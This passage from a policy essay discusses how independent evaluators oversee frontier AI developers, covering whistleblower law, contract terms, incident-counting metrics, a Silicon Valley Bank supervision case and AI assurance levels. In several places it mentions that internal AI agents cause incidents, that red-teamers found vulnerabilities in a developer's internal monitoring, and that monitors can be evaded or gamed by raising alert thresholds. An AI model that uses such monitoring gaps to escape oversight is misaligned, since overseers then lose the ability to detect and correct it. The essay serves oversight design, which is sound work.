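OpenAI has a fair argument for some control. An employee may not know which facts are sensitive, and might reveal a model's design to an evaluator who later joins a rival. But Apollo must already keep confidential information secret, whoever supplies it. Requiring notice therefore adds fairly little security and discourages the employees with the most to say.

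Under a second rule, Apollo cannot publish information from employee discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, the terms Mowshowitz quotes allow Apollo to say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Attestation is useful because employees can be wrong, and a stray remark should not be reported as fact. But OpenAI can choose to attest only to the statements it is comfortable with. Readers can learn from a refusal that something is missing, but not whether OpenAI thought the statement was false or merely unwelcome.

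### Which laws protect an employee who talks

An employee who takes a concern to a private evaluator has much less legal protection than one who takes it to the government.

| Law | Whom the employee may tell | Does it cover a private evaluator? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or certain colleagues with authority to investigate or fix the problem | No |
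| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | A government body, a manager, or a colleague with that authority, about a suspected breach of law | No |
| Federal trade secrets law, as amended in 2016 | A government official or a lawyer, in confidence, about a suspected breach of law | No |
| Securities and Exchange Commission rule 21F-17 | The commission, about a possible breach of securities law | No |
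| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in 2025 | Federal agencies, Congress or a manager | No |
| EU whistleblower directive | The employer's reporting channel or the authorities; the public in limited cases | Only if the employer makes the evaluator its channel, or the limited cases apply |

SB 53 is the most relevant of these to AI safety. Its ban on retaliation protects staff who manage the risk of critical safety incidents, as long as they have reasonable cause to believe what they report. Developers may not use a contract to stop such reports. If an employee shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the developer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

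These protections do not cover a conversation with METR. "Employee-like access" does not make METR's staff employees of the developer, so they are not colleagues under the Act, and they have no authority over anyone at the developer. A researcher in Korbak's position could have a claim if the company had dismissed him for raising the same concern with his manager, but OpenAI denies that it dismissed anyone for raising concerns. SB 53 also does not protect METR's staff if they report a developer to the attorney general, because it covers only the developer's employees.

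The federal bill, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with bipartisan support, would apply nationwide and to more kinds of employee. It would cover reports of violations of federal law, security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology, and failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger. Employees could win reinstatement and twice their lost pay. Congress could close the gap by adding to the list of people an employee may tell any evaluators who have a written agreement with a developer.

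Another possible route comes from the EU directive, which lets a company have a third party run its internal reporting channel. A developer could appoint its embedded evaluator to run the channel, and reports about breaches of the AI Act would then be protected in Europe as internal reports. It is less clear that California's courts would treat an outside channel the same way.

### Contract terms for talking to staff

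Until a statute covers these conversations, the contract has to. The developer should promise its staff the same protection for talking to the evaluator as for reporting to a confidential custodian. The agreement should add these terms:

- Any employee may contact the evaluator, and the evaluator does not tell the developer who did. Before work begins, all staff get a one-page list of what they may not discuss, such as customer data, passwords and legal advice.
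- Information that an employee gives the evaluator within these rules counts as disclosed by the developer itself. The evaluator must keep it secret, and the developer cannot call it a leak.
- Conversations take place in person or on a channel that keeps records. The evaluator holds the records, managers cannot read them, and the referee may open them if someone alleges a breach. Nobody uses disappearing messages.
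- The evaluator may ask the developer to confirm a statement without identifying its source. The developer has ten working days to answer that it is true, that it is false, with evidence, or that it is true but falls into a category the developer may redact. If the developer does not answer, the evaluator may publish the statement as unconfirmed.
- If the developer dismisses or reassigns one of the evaluator's regular contacts during the assessment or within a year of it, it gives the referee its reasons in writing within five working days. The referee hears the employee too, and publishes only whether the reasons concerned the person's dealings with the evaluator.

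## Checking whether the promises work

An overseer could sign an agreement with all of these clauses and still learn little. The developer would get confidentiality, waivers and the right to redact, while the overseer would get reports of faults it would have heard about anyway. Southwest, for example, kept disclosing violations to the FAA without fixing the system that caused them. To notice this early, the two sides should agree on what to count before work starts, and someone neutral, such as the referee or an agency's inspector general, should count it once a year.

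### Six things to count

| Measure | How to calculate it | What should cause worry |
|---|---|---|
| Reported first | Incidents the developer reported before the overseer learned of them elsewhere, divided by all known incidents | A low share, or a high share made up of trivial incidents |
| Delay | Days from an employee's first good reason to suspect an incident until the report, giving the median and the longest | A short median, with long delays for the serious incidents |
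| Access refused | Requests the developer refused or left unanswered for ten working days, divided by all requests | Refusals that cluster on one subject |
| Findings weakened | Main findings that readers of the public report have much less reason to believe than readers of the full one, divided by all main findings | Redactions that mostly affect unfavourable findings |
| Breaches by the overseer | Leaks, forbidden uses and late notices, with near misses counted separately | Any forbidden use, or no near misses at all, which suggests that nobody is looking |
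| Faults fixed | Serious faults repaired on time and retested by someone who did not make the repair, divided by all serious faults due for repair | Old faults that stay "in progress" |

California already requires developers to report critical safety incidents, so those reports are weak evidence of whether the promises work. The overseer should count them separately in the first measure. For every other report, the overseer should ask whether it would probably have learned of the incident within six months anyway. If the answer is nearly always yes, the developer is giving very little in exchange for its protection.

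Refusals are easy to undercount because evaluators who expect a refusal stop asking, so the team should also log the requests it decided not to make. The second reader who sees the complete report can judge which findings the redactions weaken in the public version. METR's May review of Anthropic's research-automation risks is a partial precedent. METR published the original and updated versions with an appendix on the differences, and an evaluator could compare its full and redacted reports in the same way.

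### Estimating the incidents nobody reported

"All known incidents" leaves out the ones that nobody found. Ecologists have a similar problem when they count fish in a lake, so they use a method called capture-recapture. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. If 60% of the second batch carry marks, they infer that they marked about 60% of the fish in the lake.

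Suppose a developer reports 12 incidents in a year. An independent search of the same period finds 5, and 3 of those are among the 12. The developer had therefore reported 3 of the 5 incidents in the search, or 60%. If those 5 are typical, the 12 reports are also about 60% of the total:

12 × 5 ÷ 3 = 20 incidents

Together the two sources cover 14 incidents, so about six are missing from both. If the developer was first to report all of its 12, it scores 86% on the first measure (12 of 14), even though it reported only about 60% of the estimated total (12 of 20).

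The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. One more match would have lowered it to 15 incidents, and one fewer would have raised it to 30. Three matches out of five are statistically compatible with a true reporting rate as low as about 15%. It is better to pool data from several years or several developers before drawing conclusions.

The more serious problem is that the estimate assumes the two sources are independent, which a larger search would not fix. Suppose there were really 40 incidents, of which 20 set off an alert and were easy to find, and 20 left only faint traces in the logs. The developer reports 12 of the easy ones, the search finds 5 of the easy ones, and 3 incidents appear in both sets. The calculation still gives a total of 20, because both sources missed all the hard ones. The developer's true reporting rate is 30%.

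The searchers will instead overestimate the total if they deliberately look where the developer does not, or if they fail to recognise that two descriptions concern the same event, because they will then find fewer matches.

The search should therefore use a different method from the developer's. If the developer relies on automated alerts, the overseer can interview staff and read a random sample of logs that triggered no alert. It can also attack the monitoring system to learn what kinds of incident would escape both methods. One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, according to results METR published in October 2026. With permission from a few senior people at the developer, the overseer can also stage harmless incidents and count how many the developer reports. The overseer knows how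 many it staged, so it doesn't have to estimate the total, although staged incidents may be easier to spot than real ones.

### Silicon Valley Bank: access without action

An overseer could still fail even if a developer reported every incident promptly and refused no requests. Bank supervisors had all the access they needed to Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a Californian bank that served technology start-ups. Its assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to over $211 billion in 2021. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term securities, which lost value as interest rates rose. On March 8, 2023, it announced that it had sold some of them at a large loss. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and California closed the bank on March 10.

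The Federal Reserve published a review of its own supervision seven weeks later. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* puts the blame first on the bank's managers and board, but also finds that supervisors did too little about the weaknesses they had identified. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* gives the details:

| Weakness | When supervisors saw it | Where things stood when the bank failed |
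|---|---|---|
| The bank kept exceeding its own limit on interest-rate risk | Examinations in 2020, 2021 and 2022 | One formal finding, in November 2022, about an unreliable model; a planned downgrade not yet issued; a full examination postponed to late 2023 |
| Poor plans for raising cash in an emergency | November 2021 | Six formal findings, with the faults in the emergency plan only partly fixed |
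| Weak board, risk management and internal audit | Late 2021 | A downgrade in August 2022; an enforcement agreement still in draft |
| New assumptions that made a projected cash shortfall look smaller | Late 2022 | An assessment under way, with no conclusions yet sent to the bank |

In autumn 2021 a new supervisory team considered lowering the bank's rating for governance. But an earlier team had rated the bank satisfactory only months before, so officials decided they needed more evidence and did not issue the lower rating until nine months later. The low rating created a presumption that an enforcement agreement would follow, but several offices had to approve the text, and they waited to see whether further examinations would add to it. According to the Federal Reserve, staff had felt pressure since 2018 to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof, although no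 formal policy required this.

Senior officials also knew about the danger. A memo dated December 1, 2022 told them that clients had withdrawn a net $49 billion that year and that the bank might have to sell securities at a loss if withdrawals continued.

The last row of the table shows how changing a measurement can make a risk look smaller. In August 2022 the bank's own stress test showed it about $18 billion short of the cash it might need within 30 days. In October it changed the test's assumptions, which reduced the requirement by about $13 billion without adding any cash. An AI developer could similarly report fewer incidents by raising the threshold for an alert. The overseer should therefore fix the definition of an incident at the start of each year and, if the developer changes a monitor, require it to run the old settings alongside the new ones for a few months.

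The supervisors' own performance reviews did not catch the problem. Each year staff of the Federal Reserve Board graded the San Francisco Reserve Bank, which supervised SVB. In 2022 they rated its supervision of large banks "Strong", the top grade, and praised the SVB team for superior ability. Supervisors had been busy, issuing 54 findings from 2019 onwards. An AI overseer that judged itself by the number of findings could make the same mistake. The sixth measure, faults fixed, is harder to satisfy with activity alone, provided serious faults are counted separately from minor ones.

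### What publishing the file taught

The Federal Reserve released the examination letters and other confidential documents with its review. Its *Preface* (2023) explains that the events were exceptional and that releasing the documents was in the public interest. It also warns that the reviewers wrote in haste and with the benefit of hindsight.

Publication let outsiders dispute the diagnosis. The review had partly blamed lighter rules and less assertive supervision after 2018. Within weeks, a witness before the House Oversight Committee (2023) used the released details to argue that supervisors had been "plenty assertive – just not about the risks that were SVB's undoing". The open findings partly support him. Of the 31 open when the bank failed, 13 concerned computer systems, data or security, and only seven concerned liquidity or interest rates. But others concerned the board and risk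 management, which were close to the causes of the failure, so the list does not show that supervisors ignored what mattered.

A second inquiry has been much less open. Bowman, vice chair for supervision since 2025, commissioned the consulting firm Starling to review the failure again. The first review was internal, rushed and limited in scope, as the Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* explains. In a September 2026 speech, Bowman said Starling's first findings were that supervisors knew or should have known of the weaknesses by March 2022, but believed it was safer for them personally to do nothing than to act and be wrong. Once (2026), in *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act*, reports that the review found the lighter rules had not caused the delays, and that Senator Elizabeth Warren called it "an embarrassing attempt to rewrite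 history".

The Federal Reserve has not released Starling's full report, so outsiders cannot settle that argument. *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) describes the first instalment as an assessment of three earlier government reviews. The second, which Bowman summarised in November, found that supervisors had taken substantial action without resolving the weaknesses, and blamed the division of authority between the Board and the regional Reserve Banks. The documents released in 2023 show how the finding of "substantial action" could be consistent with the first instalment, despite the apparent contradiction. Supervisors were active on many subjects but slow on the decisive ones. An AI agreement should provide for a similar release of documents after any incident that kills people or causes very large losses, with redactions limited to the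 closed categories.

### What the Federal Reserve has changed

Most of the changes date from after Bowman took over:

- In November 2025 the Federal Reserve published principles telling examiners to concentrate on material financial risks instead of procedures and paperwork.
- That month it also changed its ratings so that a large banking group with one rating of "Deficient-1" can still count as well managed. SVB's parent company had exactly one such rating in August 2022. The presumption that enforcement would follow a rating like that has gone too.
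- Bowman has cut the Board's supervision division by about 30%, Once reports.
- Since September 2026 examination teams have had to send supervision leaders a monthly report on any matter where they were unsure whether to act. Times of Oman's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2026) adds that examiners also have more flexibility to respond to material weaknesses.
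- In October 2026 Bowman announced that supervision would be reorganised into five regions, with one regional leader in charge, according to Berry (2026), in *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*. EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026) reports that the aim is to match authority with accountability and reduce delays.

The monthly report is the change most worth copying. It addresses examiners' fear of being wrong, because they can pass on a doubt without having to prove it. Among the other changes, a focus on material risk might have led examiners to SVB's securities sooner, but under the new rating rule a single serious weakness has milder consequences for a bank, and a smaller staff has less time to find one. It is too early to tell whether supervisors now act faster.

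An independent AI evaluator cannot order a repair, so it needs deadlines. If a serious fault is still open after 30 days, the evaluator should tell the developer's board committee. After 90 days, it should report publicly that a serious fault remains open, describing it only as far as is safe. Neither step should require consensus.

### Can evaluators be a real check if developers can end their access?

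SE Gyges's criticism of METR concerns its independence as well as slow repairs. If Anthropic can withdraw METR's access, and the two organizations' staff are friends, METR may soften its reports without anyone telling it to. Readers would see cautious, reasonable reports and couldn't know what a less friendly evaluator would have written.

METR has conceded some of this. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* also disclaims any intention of providing "meaningful oversight or accountability". METR's work has become more ambitious since 2024 but still depends on developers' consent. METR also acknowledges the social ties. The field is small, and Ryan Greenblatt, whose Signal chats with the dismissed OpenAI researchers came up in their case, now works at METR. METR is in a stronger position on money. It refuses payment from AI companies and has some income from overseers, including a contract with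 the European AI Office and support from Britain's AI Security Institute.

The best reply to the criticism is the evidence METR has obtained. METR found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring that nobody could have found without access. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied an unredacted report and other materials, so METR could tell the public whether the company had represented its evidence clearly. METR concluded that it mostly had, but wanted more analysis in places. The public would have neither result if METR had refused to work without legal powers.

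METR has been a valuable source of evidence, but it cannot stop a developer from doing anything, and a government would be making a mistake if it treated METR's reports as a substitute for regulation. One test of whether the threat of losing access affects METR's work is what happens after it criticises a developer. In May 2026 METR found Anthropic's evidence on automated research inadequate, and in October Anthropic gave it more access. That counts against the simplest version of the concern about losing access. However, METR agreed with Anthropic in both May and November that the risk was low, so neither case shows what would happen after a finding that threatened a product launch.

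A developer could make the threat less credible by guaranteeing access for two years, with six months' notice before it ends. A law could go further by requiring developers to have an evaluator at all times, while letting them change which one they use. A developer might then look for a lenient evaluator, which is why Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which has inspected American accounting firms since the scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The new body could withdraw an AI auditor's accreditation. It would also help counter the influence of social ties if it sometimes had a second team repeat part of an assessment.

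Choosing evaluators from outside the field would not solve the problem by itself. Accenture's staff probably have fewer friends among Anthropic's safety researchers than METR's staff do, but Anthropic pays Accenture's fees.

### Stating how far a conclusion rests on the developer's word

Readers also need to know how much of a report the evaluator checked for itself. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for this purpose. Each level describes how much confidence an audit can support, so a company could receive a damning report even at the highest level.

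- At AAL-1 the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system. The paper, from January 2026, calls this the peak of current practice and recommends it as the starting point for frontier AI.
- At AAL-2 the auditor gets more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and assesses risks across the whole company. This is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
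- At AAL-3 the auditor takes still less for granted. Neither this level nor the next is feasible yet.
- At AAL-4 the auditor can rule out the possibility that the company has deceived it about anything significant.

An audit might find that a developer's internal agents caused 14 incidents last year. At AAL-1, the auditor might have taken that number from the developer's own list and tested one of the monitors that list relies on. At AAL-2, the auditor would also have searched the logs and interviewed staff in several teams. Someone could still have deleted logs before the auditor arrived, and the auditor could rule that out only at AAL-4.

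METR's current access at Anthropic probably goes beyond AAL-1, since its team can see roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see. It falls well short of AAL-4 because the team works on company equipment and Anthropic withholds some categories of information. Apollo Research's work at OpenAI is harder to classify, because Apollo may examine training closely but can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved.

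As these cases suggest, giving a whole report one level can be misleading. An evaluator may have tested a monitor itself but taken the company's word for how many agents the monitor covers. It would be better to give each main finding its own level, with a sentence on what the evaluator did not check. Once an accrediting body exists, it should assign the levels. Otherwise METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, where several of the paper's authors work, would be grading their own audits.

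A level also needs an expiry condition. Brundage and colleagues point out that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a developer changes its models and software. They want each finding to list the assumptions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one of them fails. For example, a finding that assumes a monitor covers every internal agent should lapse the day the developer runs any agent outside it. The developer will know this before the evaluator does, so the agreement should require it to tell the evaluator within one working day.
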